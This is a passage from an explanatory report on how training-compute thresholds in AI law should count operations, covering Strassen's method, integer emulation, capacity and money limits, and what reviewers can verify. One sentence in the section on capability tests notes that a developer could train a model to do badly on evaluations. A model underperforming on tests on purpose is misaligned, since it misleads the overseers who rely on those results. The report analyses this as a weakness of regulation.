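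Under this wording, the total would be predictable before training and would not change with future discoveries. The theorem that the exponent is 9/4 allows much better block schemes than today's, but the threshold would not need revising if someone found one.

The wording does count operations that no chip performed, and some experts on compute accounting would object. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, want developers to count all the compute they use, "not simply theoretical" compute. For example, some training methods cause many multiplications by zero, which are unnecessary in theory but which the hardware still performs. They also regard the exclusion of recomputation as a loophole.

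Their principle is meant to stop developers from gaming the total, but taken literally it leads to counting the operations performed, which a developer could reduce by using Strassen's method. The theoretical count is lower than the performed count in their example but higher with fast multiplication, so a law that took the larger of the two would serve their purpose in both cases. Every developer near the threshold would then have to measure both counts. The law would also penalise developers who save memory by repeating calculations, since repeating the whole forward pass would raise the total by a third.

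A nominal count also needs a rule for work that the program skips, such as the half of the attention comparisons that involve later tokens. In the earlier example with contexts of 131,072 tokens, counting all the comparisons gives a total 1.5 times as high as counting half of them. For that model, the choice of rule changes the count more than two levels of Strassen's method would. Counting only the comparisons that affect the output seems fairest.

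### Layers with no schoolbook version

Some layers do not compute a matrix product, or can compute their output in several standard ways. Examples include Strassen-Tile, the layer with learned coefficients, and state-space models. *Beyond FLOPs* (Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn) lists state-space models among the designs that could produce capable models with fewer training operations than a transformer.

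In a simple state-space model, each channel keeps a small set of numbers, the state, and updates it with every token. With a state of 16 numbers, this takes about 80 operations per token. A weighted sum over all the earlier tokens gives the same output but takes an average of about 8,200 operations per token in a context of 8,192 tokens. Both are textbook methods, and their counts differ by a factor of about 100.

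A sensible fallback is to count the operations in the method the developer used, but to count any matrix product inside it as 2mkn operations. For a state-space model, this gives 80 or 8,200 operations, depending on the program. Part of the model is then still counted by the operations performed, which has the usual drawbacks. The regulator could remove them by publishing a reference method for each common type of layer. Fast convolution also needs a reference method, which should be direct convolution.

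A developer could use the fallback to lower a model's count by starting a Strassen-Tile layer with the exact coefficients of two-level Strassen and letting training change them slightly. The layer would no longer be an ordinary matrix product, so its count would fall from 64 multiplications per pair of tiles to 49. Few developers would redesign a model for that, but a regulator could prevent it by treating any layer that closely reproduces an ordinary product as an ordinary product.

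### A performed count

A legislator who prefers the performed count could write "the operations that the hardware executed". This wording matches the ordinary meaning of computation "used" and needs no reference methods for unusual layers. If the purpose of the law were to limit electricity or chip use, it would also reward real savings.

Counting the operations actually executed suits a law about capability less well, because identical models could fall on different sides of the threshold and developers could only guess the total before training. It would also give developers near the threshold a reason to use Strassen's method on chips where it wastes time.

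Updating the threshold would not solve these problems. Lowering it by a factor of 1.3 to allow for two levels of recursion would also cover developers who use the schoolbook method and whose nominal count is below the old threshold.

### "Operations" and integer emulation

Heim and Koessler count "operations" of any type, because training may not always rely on floating-point arithmetic. Their wording covers integer operations, which the EU's definition leaves out. This matters for fast matrix multiplication because the programs that kept Strassen's method from leaking information between tokens did so by using 8-bit integers.

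Integer arithmetic can also replace floating-point arithmetic. A device that handles only single digits can multiply 23 by 47 by splitting each number into its digits and forming four products: 2×4, 2×7, 3×4 and 3×7. Shifting these to the correct places and adding gives 800 + 140 + 120 + 21 = 1,081. A program can likewise split each matrix into matrices whose entries have fewer digits, then multiply those on a chip's fast low-precision units. TOP500 bans the integer version of this method from its benchmark, along with methods that solve the benchmark's equations in low precision and then refine the answer.

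Emulation is of current interest in scientific computing because new AI chips are much faster in low precision than in the 64-bit arithmetic that simulations traditionally use. *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* (Matsuoka, 2026) sets out conditions under which 8-bit floating-point products could handle most of the matrix multiplication in such programs with 64-bit accuracy. AI training rarely needs that much accuracy, so a developer would have little reason to emulate 64-bit numbers. A developer would be more likely to emulate 16-bit numbers with 8-bit integers.

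Take the earlier run with a nominal count of 1.2×10^25, and suppose the developer splits every number into two integer pieces. The possible totals are very different:

- Floating-point operations performed: almost none.
- Operations of any type performed: about 4.8×10^25.
- Operations by the definition suggested above: 1.2×10^25.

If a threshold counts "operations" rather than "floating-point operations", a developer can't avoid it by using integer arithmetic. But this wording can overcount a run that emulates floating-point arithmetic with integer operations, and a developer can still lower the count with Strassen's method. The wording works best with a nominal count, in which multiplying two matrix entries counts as one multiplication, however many pieces the chip splits it into.

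### Chip-hours and money

A law could also count capacity instead of operations. Capacity is the number of chips times the hours of use times the peak speed, which is the European Commission's hardware formula without the utilisation factor. The run in the worked example would therefore come to 2.37×10^25 whichever utilisation figure the developer uses. A program that performs fewer operations but takes longer would raise the total, so nobody would adopt Strassen's method just to get below the threshold. A faster program would still lower the total, by at most about a tenth on an H20 with one level of Strassen's method.

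A threshold on capacity would have to be higher, because chips never reach their peak speed for a whole run. At 40% utilisation, performing 10^25 operations takes a capacity of 2.5×10^25. If the threshold were set at that capacity, a developer whose chips reach 30% utilisation would cross it after 7.5×10^24 operations, and one whose chips reach 50% would cross it after 1.25×10^25. These counts differ by a factor of 1.67, which is more than the difference between the nominal and performed counts for two levels of fast multiplication. A capacity rule therefore replaces one dependence on software with a larger one. The rule must also specify the peak speed for the number format in use and exclude the doubled speeds that chip makers quote for matrices in which half the entries are zero.

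A threshold in money also depends on efficiency, and the amount of computation it corresponds to changes over time. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the performance that a dollar of AI chips buys has grown by 49% a year since 2023. At that rate, a fixed sum pays for 1.3 times as many operations after eight months. Two levels of Strassen's method could provide at most the same gain, and only once.

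Combining a limit on money with a limit on operations can help or hurt, depending on whether a model must exceed both or just one. If a law covers only models that exceed both, as the first version of New York's did, a developer can escape it by staying under either limit. Casper and colleagues recommend that each limit trigger the duties by itself, because developers can trade money for compute, for example by paying people to write data instead of using a lot of compute to generate it cheaply.

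### Capability tests and other criteria

Capability tests do not depend on the multiplication algorithm. A model trained with Strassen's method scores the same as one trained identically but with schoolbook multiplication, unless rounding errors have made it worse, in which case the test correctly gives it a lower score.

Heim and Koessler describe serious weaknesses in capability tests as a replacement for operation counts. The tests come too late to show whether a developer should secure its systems before a training run begins. Small changes in the wording of a question can change the result, and it is hard to prove that a model lacks an ability. A developer can also choose favourable tests or train the model to do badly on them. Heim and Koessler would therefore use operation counts to choose which models to test.

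"Effective compute" is a model's training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms and data, relative to some older method. Two levels of Strassen's method would divide the performed compute by 1.3 and multiply the efficiency by 1.3, leaving the product unchanged. This makes the measure attractive in theory, but someone must choose a performance test as the yardstick and measure the model after training, and the figure may reveal a company's trade secrets. Heim and Koessler advise regulators against using it for now.

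A threshold can also be relative, for example a tenth of the compute used to train the largest model at the time. If every developer adopted a fast algorithm, the threshold would fall with their operation counts, and the same models would exceed it. A relative threshold would still favour a developer who alone adopted the algorithm, and developers could not be sure of its level when their training run ended.

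The simplest and most useful addition is to let the regulator designate a capable model that falls below the threshold, as the European Commission can. A developer then gains much less by lowering its operation count. California's definition doesn't allow this, so its wording has to be more exact.

### What an outside reviewer can check

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the regimes it compares all rely on figures that developers report and have no independent technical way to verify them. How much a reviewer could do about this depends on the threshold's wording.

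| Threshold counts | Effect of a fast algorithm | What the reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal operations | none | model design, parameters, training tokens |
| Performed operations | up to an eighth less for one level | the training software, or counters on the chips |
| Chip-hours × peak speed | less only if the run is shorter | chip records, number format |
| Money | less only if the run is cheaper | invoices, or an agreed price for chips the developer owns |
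| Capability | none, unless rounding errors harm the model | access to the trained model |

In a nominal count, the number of tokens is harder to verify than the number of parameters, which follows from the size of the stored model. If the developer in the worked run left a third of the 10 trillion tokens out of its report, it would arrive at 8×10^24 operations. Together with the chip records, that count would imply a utilisation of 34%, which would look unremarkable. A reviewer should therefore ask for the training log and multiply the number of steps by the tokens in each batch.

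To check a performed count, the reviewer would have to see the software run. One practical method is to repeat a few training steps with hardware counters on, subtract recomputation, and multiply the average per step by the total number of steps. This works only if the developer has kept the exact software and the repeated steps are typical.

Cloud companies can help with chip records. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) proposes "compute accounting", in which the provider estimates how much compute a customer has consumed. The provider does not need to know what the customer was doing, because the customer's total is an upper limit for any single training run. An H100 at peak speed in BF16 needs 2.8 million hours for 10^25 operations, so a customer who rented fewer hours cannot have performed that many operations in this format. In FP8, the limit is half that. If the law uses the nominal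 count, the provider should lower the limit, to 2.15 million hours in BF16, because two levels of Strassen's method could in theory fit 10^25 nominal operations into that time. The check fails if a developer spreads a run over several providers or uses its own chips.

Energy use is a weaker check. An H100 draws up to about 700 watts, so the 6.65 million chip-hours of the worked run would take up to 4.7 gigawatt-hours, plus whatever the rest of the data centre needs. A reviewer who found three times that on the electricity bill would have good reason to look for an undeclared run. But Casper and colleagues observe that devices differ in how much power they use for the same computation. An energy figure is also far too rough to separate 9.5×10^24 operations from 1.2×10^25.

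Casper and colleagues would also require developers to report, for each activity, the calculation and the reasons for any estimate or exemption. A developer could add a line stating the multiplication algorithm with very little effort.

### Two months of growth

Using two levels of Strassen's method for every matrix product reduces the number of operations performed by a factor of 64/49, or about 1.31. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or doubled every 5.2 months. At that pace, training compute grows by a factor of 1.31 in two months.

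The other comparison is with software progress, the better algorithms and data that reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 essay in Epoch AI's newsletter, Anson Ho estimates this progress at about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. Ho stresses that the evidence is poor. Published estimates for the first stage of training range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, and much of the measured progress may come from better data instead of new algorithms.

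| Fast scheme on all operations | Reduction factor | Growth in frontier compute | Software progress (80% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One level | 1.14 | 1.0 month | 0.7 months (0.4–2.3) |
| Two levels | 1.31 | 2.0 months | 1.4 months (0.8–4.6) |
| Three levels | 1.49 | 3.0 months | 2.1 months (1.2–6.9) |

These effects occur only once. After a developer adopts two levels, its performed count stays at 49/64 of the nominal count, while the other two trends continue. The EU has not changed its threshold since it passed the AI Act in mid-2024. Fivefold annual growth would have multiplied the compute of the largest runs by more than 50 in the two and a half years since.

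A nominal count removes only the effect of the matrix multiplication algorithm, which is small. Better data and model designs reduce both the nominal and the actual number of operations needed to reach a given capability, so a regulator who adopts the nominal count must still review the threshold as often as before.

The number of models involved is also small. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, of which 81 are above 10^26. If the other 84 are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, about ten have nominal counts between 1 and 1.31 times the EU's threshold of 10^25. All ten would drop below it only if every developer used two levels of fast multiplication throughout.

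Heim and Koessler wrote in 2024 that the exact method of measuring compute is not critical, because training runs grow so fast. The figures support this claim for deciding how high to set a threshold. It holds less well for an individual developer, who may be fined for choosing the wrong method.

### The dispute over compute thresholds

Researchers disagree about whether laws should use compute thresholds. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) describes three positions: that they are desirable if done well, that lawmakers should avoid them because compute is a poor proxy for risk, and that they are acceptable only when combined with measures closer to the risk.

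The best-known critic is the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who argued in 2024 that training compute is a poor measure of risk and that thresholds based on it may soon be obsolete. *Bigger Might Not Be Better* (van der Geest, 2025) bases its criticism on human rights. The Dutch tax agency looked for benefit fraud with a simple algorithm that needed hardly any compute. It wrongly flagged minority and low-income families, some of whom were driven into debt or lost their children. Van der Geest would keep operation counts as one input among many, alongside assessments of how people use a system and whom it affects.

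Defenders of compute thresholds mostly accept that compute is a crude proxy. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes a threshold as a filter that triggers further scrutiny, and recommends a mechanism for updating it. Heim and Koessler reply to Hooker that most AI rules, including those on bias and discrimination, should not depend on compute anyway. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) adds that the stakes depend on what the threshold triggers. Requiring registration does little harm if the threshold catches the wrong model, but a ban would need much better evidence. Until governments can evaluate risks well themselves, cost and compute may be the only workable measures.

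Of the claims made by defenders of compute thresholds, fast multiplication most weakens the claim that compute is hard to circumvent. Strassen's method is a limited exception to that claim if the threshold uses a performed count (the operations actually executed), but the claim holds if it uses a nominal count (the operations standard multiplication would take).

It also strengthens the complaint that there is no agreed way to measure training compute. Better wording would settle which of the two counts applies, even though better instruments would not.

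Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn say that thresholds may lead developers to prefer designs with fewer operations solely because of the law. Fast multiplication is an unusually clear example, because a model design that needs fewer operations may at least save money, while using Strassen's method on a chip poorly suited to it only adds to the cost.

Critics mainly object that efficient architectures will make today's thresholds obsolete. Fast multiplication adds very little to that objection, because it contributes a factor of at most 1.3 with two levels of recursion, while the best guess for all software progress is tenfold a year. Better data and distillation are much stronger evidence that the thresholds are becoming outdated.

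Defining a matrix product does not answer the objections about deployment. The Dutch algorithm would be just as harmful, and just as far below any threshold, however it multiplied its matrices. Nor does the definition help with compute spent after training, because a training threshold stops counting when training ends. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that a model trained below a threshold may match one above it if its users let it compute for longer on each answer, at least until further computing stops helping. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that none of the regimes it reviews attaches a duty to compute spent after training, but it still describes training thresholds as useful as a first screen.
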